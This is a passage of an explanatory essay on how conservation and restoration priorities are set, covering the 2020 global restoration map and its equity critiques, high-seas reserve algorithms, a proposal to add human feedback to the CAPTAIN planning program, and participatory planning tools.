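The board received the recommendations on 5 May 2026. According to ASMFC (2026), it told the modelers to make the changes and test the new functions against the existing model, but passed no motion. The bay's technical committee will review the results and report back.

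The slides presented at that meeting allowed three to four months for the new runs. The board could then start a formal amendment, Draft Addendum X, which would need one to three months of drafting and 30 days of public comment before a final vote. *ASMFC Summer Meeting* (Beal, 2026) does not list the horseshoe crab board among those due to meet in August. The 2021 values remain official until the board adopts an addendum. The male-only quota for 2027 is already set, and the board can keep it through 2028 without running the model again.

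## Global priority maps and the use of local preferences

The Delaware Bay commission could ask fishers and conservationists what they valued because its decision concerned one bay, but researchers who map priorities for the whole world cannot ask everyone. The best-known map of this kind, in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* (Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues, 2020), ranks the world's farmland by how much wildlife and the climate would gain if it returned to a natural state, and by what this would cost.

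### How the map combines species, carbon and cost

The researchers divided the world's land into 5.6 million squares, each about 5 km across, and found 2,870 million hectares that people had converted to crops or pasture. They estimated each square's original ecosystem, usually from its remaining natural vegetation. The program could select land for forest restoration only where forest had probably stood, which avoids the main fault of the tree-potential map by Bastin and colleagues.

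The measure for wildlife was the extinction risk of about 20,000 species of mammals, birds and amphibians. If a species once had A hectares of habitat and now has x, its risk is

1 − (x/A)^0.25

A species with 10 percent of its habitat left has a risk of 0.44. Restoring another 10 percent lowers the risk by 0.11. For a species that still has 60 percent, the same addition lowers the risk by only 0.03, so the formula favours species that have lost the most habitat.

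The carbon benefit is the difference between what natural vegetation and soil could hold and what the farmland holds now. The cost is the farm profit lost over 40 years plus the expense of restoration. For a fixed total area, the program chooses the squares that maximize

Σᵢ xᵢ(w_s sᵢ + w_b bᵢ)/cᵢ

where xᵢ is the share of square i to restore, sᵢ is its carbon benefit, bᵢ its benefit for species and cᵢ its cost. The weights w_s and w_b set how much carbon counts against species. Strassburg and colleagues call this "a subjective decision that must be made by decision-makers", and they ran the program with ten different pairs of weights. Dividing by cost is also a value choice. It means that halving the cost of a square raises its score as much as doubling its benefits.

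The figures below show what restoring 15 percent of converted land, about 430 million hectares, would achieve under different objectives. Some are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Objective | Expected extinctions avoided | Carbon dioxide stored (gigatonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Species only | 63% | 245 |
| Carbon only | 41% | 335 |
| Species and carbon | 60% | 299 |
| Species, carbon and cost | 57% | 275 |
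| Lowest cost only | 21% | 131 |

The widely reported finding is that restoring 15 percent of converted land in priority areas could avoid 60 percent of expected extinctions. That figure matches the plan that ignores cost. In the model, past habitat loss would cause 1,666 species to die out, so 60 percent is about 1,000 species. Including cost makes the plan 27 percent cheaper and reduces each benefit only slightly.

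These long-term figures assume that species return to restored habitat and that nobody clears more natural land. The 299 gigatonnes equal 30 percent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution. Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022) gives the amount as 14 percent of all emissions since the nineteenth century.

### Why poor people's land looks cheap

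Strassburg and colleagues estimated lost profit by multiplying each crop's yield by its market price and assuming that 20 percent of the result was profit. They discounted future profits by 5 percent a year. In the following invented example, a commercial farm and a family plot offer the same benefits for species and carbon. All amounts are per hectare.

| | Commercial farm | Family plot |
|---|---|---|
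| Value of yearly harvest | $1,500 | $500 |
| Yearly profit at 20% | $300 | $100 |
| Value of 40 years' profit | $5,148 | $1,716 |
| Total cost, with $2,000 for restoration | $7,148 | $3,716 |

The family plot scores almost twice as high as the commercial farm, so the program restores it first.

The 20 percent margin makes sense for a business, which stops paying for seed, fuel and workers when it stops farming. A family that does its own work and eats most of its crop loses nearly the whole harvest unless its members find other jobs. If the model counted the full $500 a year, the plot would cost $10,580 and the commercial farm would come first.

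Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022) made this objection in general terms in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*. Farmers without capital produce less for sale, so their land looks cheap, and they are also less likely to have secure rights to it or access to a court. Strassburg and colleagues took restoration costs from projects in Brazil and adjusted them mainly for each country's farm wages, so their map also shows lower costs where workers earn less.

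Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, examined where the priority areas were on the version of the map that includes cost. About 85 percent of the top-priority squares were in the tropics. If the world followed the map, the Philippines would give up 97 percent of its farmland and Nepal 84 percent, while the United States and Germany would each give up 0.1 percent or less. Countries had more priority land if they were poorer, more unequal, short of food or dependent on farm jobs.

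The pattern also held within tropical countries. Schultz and colleagues used night-time light as a rough measure of development. In an average country, the darkest squares were about 15 percentage points more likely to be priorities than the brightest. The most populated squares were about 10 points more likely to be priorities than the least populated, so the priority areas are not just empty land.

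These results don't show how much of the pattern comes from the cost term. Tropical land would rank high even without it, because restored tropical forest stores a lot of carbon and shelters many species. Repeating the analysis on the map that leaves out cost would separate the effect of cost from the effect of these benefits.

### Kerala and the published objections

The map ranks most of Kerala, a state in southern India, as top priority for restoration. Kerala has 33 million people, and many of its farms mix crops with trees that store carbon and support wildlife. Forrest Fleischman and colleagues argue that the choice of baseline implies removing people, because the model compares farmland with old-growth vegetation and with soil as it was before people settled the land. The model has no option for adding trees to a farm while the family stays, although other research finds that restoration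 often works alongside farming.

The carbon figures also inflated the gain from restoring such farms. The model used 6 tonnes of carbon per hectare for the vegetation on all converted land. Jonathan Doelman, a land-use researcher at the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency, objected that Indonesian farms with trees hold between 37 and more than 100 tonnes. If natural forest would hold 150 tonnes, restoring land with 6 gains 144, but restoring a farm with 60 gains only 90. Strassburg's team replied with a more detailed analysis that used 40 tonnes for mixed landscapes, and the total carbon stayed within their original margin of error. This answers the objection to the global total but doesn't show that Kerala should still be red, since individual places can drop in the ranking while the total barely changes.

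Food was another point of dispute. In IIASA's *Pinpointing high impact areas for ecosystem restoration* (2020), Piero Visconti, one of the mapmakers, said the approach could deliver its benefits with "negligible impacts on food production". The claim depends on a scenario in which farmers close three-quarters of the gap between their present yields and what their land could produce with rain alone. The world could then restore 55 percent of its converted land and still grow as much food as now. But a country's total harvest can stay the same while the families who gave up their land go hungry. Fleischman and colleagues add that more intensive farming also harms the environment.

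The mapmakers had written in the original paper that their analysis left out social equity and land tenure, and that local planning should address both. In their reply to the critics, they called the maps "a starting point" that was never meant to guide local work directly. They also argued that well-planned restoration can create jobs and strengthen communities. Fleischman told Mongabay that the people with the most to gain might also have the most to lose.

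The paper gives some support to each side. It reports that governments were already using the team's software to explore targets under the UN biodiversity convention, so the critics had reason to expect the maps to influence policy. But planners in Brazil had added their own goals to the software, including jobs in the Caatinga, a poor, dry region in the northeast. The mapmakers recommend this kind of local adaptation.

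Fleischman and colleagues doubt that adapting global priorities to local preferences at the end is enough. If local people join only after scientists have published the priorities, they have to argue against a decision that powerful organizations may already support. Fleischman and colleagues would rather have the people who live on the land also help set the global agenda.

### Do global maps help at all?

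In *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, Wyborn and Evans (2021) object to global priority maps in general. They counted more than 150 journal articles published since 2000 that mapped or ranked the world for conservation. A global map needs the same kind of data everywhere, so it leaves out knowledge that doesn't fit a uniform grid, such as customary rules about who may gather wood in a forest and when. It also looks neutral, although its makers chose what to count. Wyborn and Evans argue that journals and funders reward these maps so generously that the maps crowd out local studies, and they ask mapmakers to state what real-world change they expect a map to cause.

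They also point out that few national climate or biodiversity plans use these maps. If governments ignore the maps, they will not displace many farmers because of them, which weakens the critics' objection as well as the mapmakers' case that the maps are useful. The maps may instead influence conservation through international charities, which have used global maps to decide where to work and to raise money.

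In 2022, Chaplin-Kramer, Brauman and their co-authors, including Strassburg and Visconti, replied in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales* that conservation does not have to choose between local and global knowledge. They agreed that conservation has to be rooted in local places, but argued that decisions need information at several scales.

The best evidence for a global view comes from the restoration study. If every country restored 15 percent of its own converted land, species would benefit 28 percent less than under the global plan, and the cost would be 52 percent higher. No national planner could discover this from national data. But the global plan gets its advantage by requiring some countries to give up most of their farmland for benefits that the whole world shares. Whether that is fair depends largely on who pays, which the objective does not account for.

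A fairer plan may provide nearly the same benefits. In one scenario, Strassburg and colleagues limited restoration in each country to the land that higher yields would free up. The benefits stayed within 3 percent of those of the unrestricted plan, and each country kept its present level of food production.

### The same problem on the high seas

In *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms for high seas conservation*, Chapman, Oestreich and colleagues raised similar concerns while countries were negotiating the high seas treaty adopted in 2023. Programs that choose marine reserves on the high seas usually try to protect wildlife with as little loss to fishing as possible. The available data cover industrial fishing and seabed mining, which only a few countries carry out. An island village may depend on tuna that grow up on the high seas and later swim into coastal waters, but its catch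 is not in the data. The programs therefore leave out the village's loss entirely, whereas the restoration map counts a poor farmer's loss at a low price.

Changing the target might not fix this. A program could maximize the fish that move from reserves into coastal waters, but the extra catch might only lower the price of exports to richer countries. Chapman and colleagues therefore want coastal communities to help set the objective, and they would include local and Indigenous knowledge only with the continuing consent of the people who hold it.

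They also suggest comparing many plans that score almost as well as the best one, and choosing among them by who gains and who loses. If the top plan scores 100 but reduces one village's catch by a third, a plan that scores 98 and reduces it by 5 percent may be the better choice. Marxan users already get many good plans from repeated runs, so this step would be easy to add.

### Adding human feedback to CAPTAIN

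*Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, November 2025, revised August 2026) proposes including local preferences in the objective. The proposal builds on CAPTAIN, the program that learns in simulation which places to protect, and uses a method that AI companies use to make chatbots behave as people prefer.

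The program would first make a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would respond to it, the program would turn their responses into a score, and it would then make a new plan with the reward

total reward = R + α × H

where R is the usual reward for wildlife and cost, H is the score from human feedback, and α sets how much the feedback counts. The cycle could repeat until people were satisfied.

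Suppose plan X scores 100 for R and 20 for H, while plan Y scores 90 and 60. Y has the higher total, R + αH, when α is above 0.25. If α is 0, what people said has no effect on the program's choice.

Silvestro and colleagues describe three ways of producing H:

- **Paired choices.** People see two plans and say which they prefer. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each plan a value u so that the chance of someone preferring plan 1 to plan 2 is 1/(1 + e^(u₂ − u₁)). If 75 percent of people prefer plan 1, its value is about 1.1 higher.
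- **Marked places.** People mark sites such as hunting grounds on a map, and the software spreads the marks into a surface of rewards or penalties.
- **Survey text.** A language model converts written or spoken answers into numbers that represent patterns of preference.

### The loudest group and the worst-off group

Feedback can misrepresent a community even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 70 of 100 responses come from ranchers with good internet access and 30 come from herders, who make up most of the population. If the software pools the answers, it will learn mainly what the ranchers want. Silvestro and colleagues call this elite capture, because the people who are easiest to reach or most confident with computers have the most influence on the reward.

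One remedy is to score each group separately and give disadvantaged groups more weight in the average. But an average can still hide a serious loss to one group, as in this example with three groups and scores out of 10.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Plan 1 has the highest average score, but plan 2 is best under a rule that maximizes the score of the worst-off group. To get plan 2 from a weighted average, planners would have to give group 3 more than half of the total weight.

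Silvestro and colleagues prefer the worst-off rule because it stops the program from sacrificing a minority's livelihood to please a larger group. But the rule can be too strict. A third plan that scored 9, 9 and 4.9 would lose to plan 2, although two groups would gain 4 points each and the third would lose only 0.1. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since a group can block every plan except its favourite by scoring the others zero.

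Paired choices also pose a more technical problem for the worst-off rule, because they show only how much better one plan is than another for a group, not how good either plan is. Group 3's choices would fit equally well if both its scores were 5 points higher. Plan 1 would then score 9, 9 and 6, plan 2 would score 5, 5 and 10, and the worst-off rule would switch to plan 1. The average would favor plan 1 either way.

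Planners could avoid this by including the present situation among the options and giving it a score of 0 for every group. A negative score would then mean that a plan leaves the group worse off than it is now. But a community that has already lost its land might not accept the present as the baseline.

### Testing the proposal

Silvestro and colleagues describe an architecture and report no results from any community. They plan to test it first with language models that play local officials, community representatives and other stakeholders. These tests would show which form of feedback the software handles best, how much feedback is needed to change a plan, and what happens when answers contradict each other.

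The researchers insist that simulated answers are only for calibration and must never replace real people, partly because language models' training data contain so little Indigenous knowledge. This limit is sensible, and testing on simulations first would spare communities from trying out faulty software. But calibration could still affect the outcome: if paired choices work well with language models, the developers may settle on that format, even though real villagers might explain their preferences better by walking the land with a planner.

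Paired choices also restrict what people can say, because the program generates both plans and someone who dislikes both can only pick the less bad one unless the survey includes "neither". Fleischman and colleagues' objection about timing also applies, since the first plan exists before anyone local has given an opinion. The feedback could still change which places the program selects, which a consultation on how to carry out a finished plan usually doesn't allow.

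Even if the software worked perfectly, someone would have to choose α. Its developers suggest trying a range of values to see what wildlife would lose as people's satisfaction rises. The resulting curve would inform the choice, but a ministry that wanted a particular reserve could still pick a low α and describe the plan as based on local feedback.

Someone must also define the groups. In the three-group example, if planners merged groups 2 and 3 and averaged their scores, plan 1 would score 9 and 5, and plan 2 would score 5 and 5. The lowest score would be 5 for both plans, and the calculation would no longer reflect group 3's objection. Someone also decides who speaks for each group. A village head and the women who collect firewood may want different things from the same forest.

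People's answers also depend on what they expect in return. Silvestro and colleagues mention shares of tourism income, payments for protecting a water supply and stronger property rights. A herder might rate a reserve at 2 without compensation and at 7 with secure grazing elsewhere. Planners would therefore need to agree on the offer before collecting feedback, or collect the feedback again afterwards.

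This kind of feedback takes a lot of work, as it did in Delaware Bay even with only 14 participants. The CAPTAIN proposal would require something similar in every place it covered, probably with people who have less time and less reason to trust the organizers.

### Sacred sites and the right to refuse

The proposal would make a sacred site part of the reward. Suppose closing a sacred grove to visitors would add 8 points to a plan's wildlife score, and local people's marks on the map give the closure a penalty of 5, which is multiplied by α. If α is 1, the program closes the grove, because 8 is more than 5. If α is 2, the penalty is 10 and the grove stays open. A constraint would keep the grove open at every value of α unless the community agreed to close it.

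Spreading the marks into a surface could also turn a one-hectare grove into a mild penalty over several square kilometres. The program might then avoid nearby land that nobody asked it to avoid, while the penalty at the grove itself would be too weak. Some communities won't want to mark such places at all. Silvestro and colleagues point out that their models are small enough to run offline, so the data could stay under local control.

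A right to refuse is even harder to express as a reward. International standards call for the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples to projects on their land. If the reward is a sum of scores, a refusal is only a low score that gains elsewhere can outweigh. The worst-off rule doesn't solve this, because if a community rejects every plan, the program still returns the plan that the community dislikes least. Silvestro and colleagues suggest higher weights partly to uphold Indigenous sovereignty, but a higher weight only means that it takes larger gains elsewhere to outweigh a community's refusal.

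Such rights therefore belong in constraints. The program would leave a community's land out of the plan until the community agreed, and would run again if the community changed its mind. This could make a target such as 30 percent impossible to reach. Planners would then know that the target conflicts with people's rights, whereas a weighted sum would hide the conflict.

Some disputes remain even with constraints. Hunter-gatherers, miners and fishers may all use the same area, and a program can't determine whose refusal counts. A court, a government or the communities themselves must settle that first.

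Many other concerns are matters of degree and work better as objectives. In *Navigating Spatial Trade-offs in Restoration Planning*, Moreno-Faguett, Castillo-Mandujano and colleagues planned restoration across 30 percent of Chile and scored land by how likely restoration was to last despite fires, invasive species and human pressure. Planners often exclude risky land, which can rule out valuable places just beyond an arbitrary cutoff. When the researchers instead made this likelihood an objective, the program replaced about 17 percent of the selected squares. The score for lasting success rose by 11 percentage points, and each of the other goals lost less than 5. The distance people walk to collect firewood could also be an objective, because they may accept a slightly longer walk in exchange for something else.

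### Planning tools already in use

Governments can already let more people take part in planning without CAPTAIN. UN Biodiversity Lab's *Summary of Tools for Participatory Spatial Planning* compares three free online tools that need less technical skill than ordinary planning software.

| Tool | Objective | What users can change | Can users upload local data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Include as much as possible of what users value within an area limit | Weights and constraints | No, but staff can add national data for a fee |
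| Marxan Planning Platform | Meet targets at the lowest cost | Targets, constraints and other settings | Yes |
| WePlan-Forests | Gain the most for species and carbon per unit of cost | The area target, and whether to focus on benefits, cost or both | No |

A group using ELSA can raise the weight on water, run the program again and see how the map changes. This lets everyone in the room see the values behind the map. But the tools are designed mainly for national officials, UN offices and charities, so villagers take part only if one of these invites them.

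Of these tools, the Marxan platform most easily accepts a community's own map, but it also requires the most expertise. WePlan-Forests is simpler. Its main objective, like that of the 2020 restoration map, divides benefits by a cost that includes lost income from the land, so it may rank poor farmers' land as the best value. Officials can remove that bias by choosing to maximize benefits regardless of cost, but the tool would still lack information about who lives there.

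UN Biodiversity Lab reports that teams in 13 countries have made national maps with versions of ELSA, and that these maps informed policies on water, climate and protected areas. This account comes from an organization that offers the tool, and it doesn't establish whether the plans differed from what officials would have chosen anyway, or whether people living in the selected places were better off. Researchers could usefully follow similar districts planned with and without local participation, and record the condition of the land and the income and land rights of the people on it.
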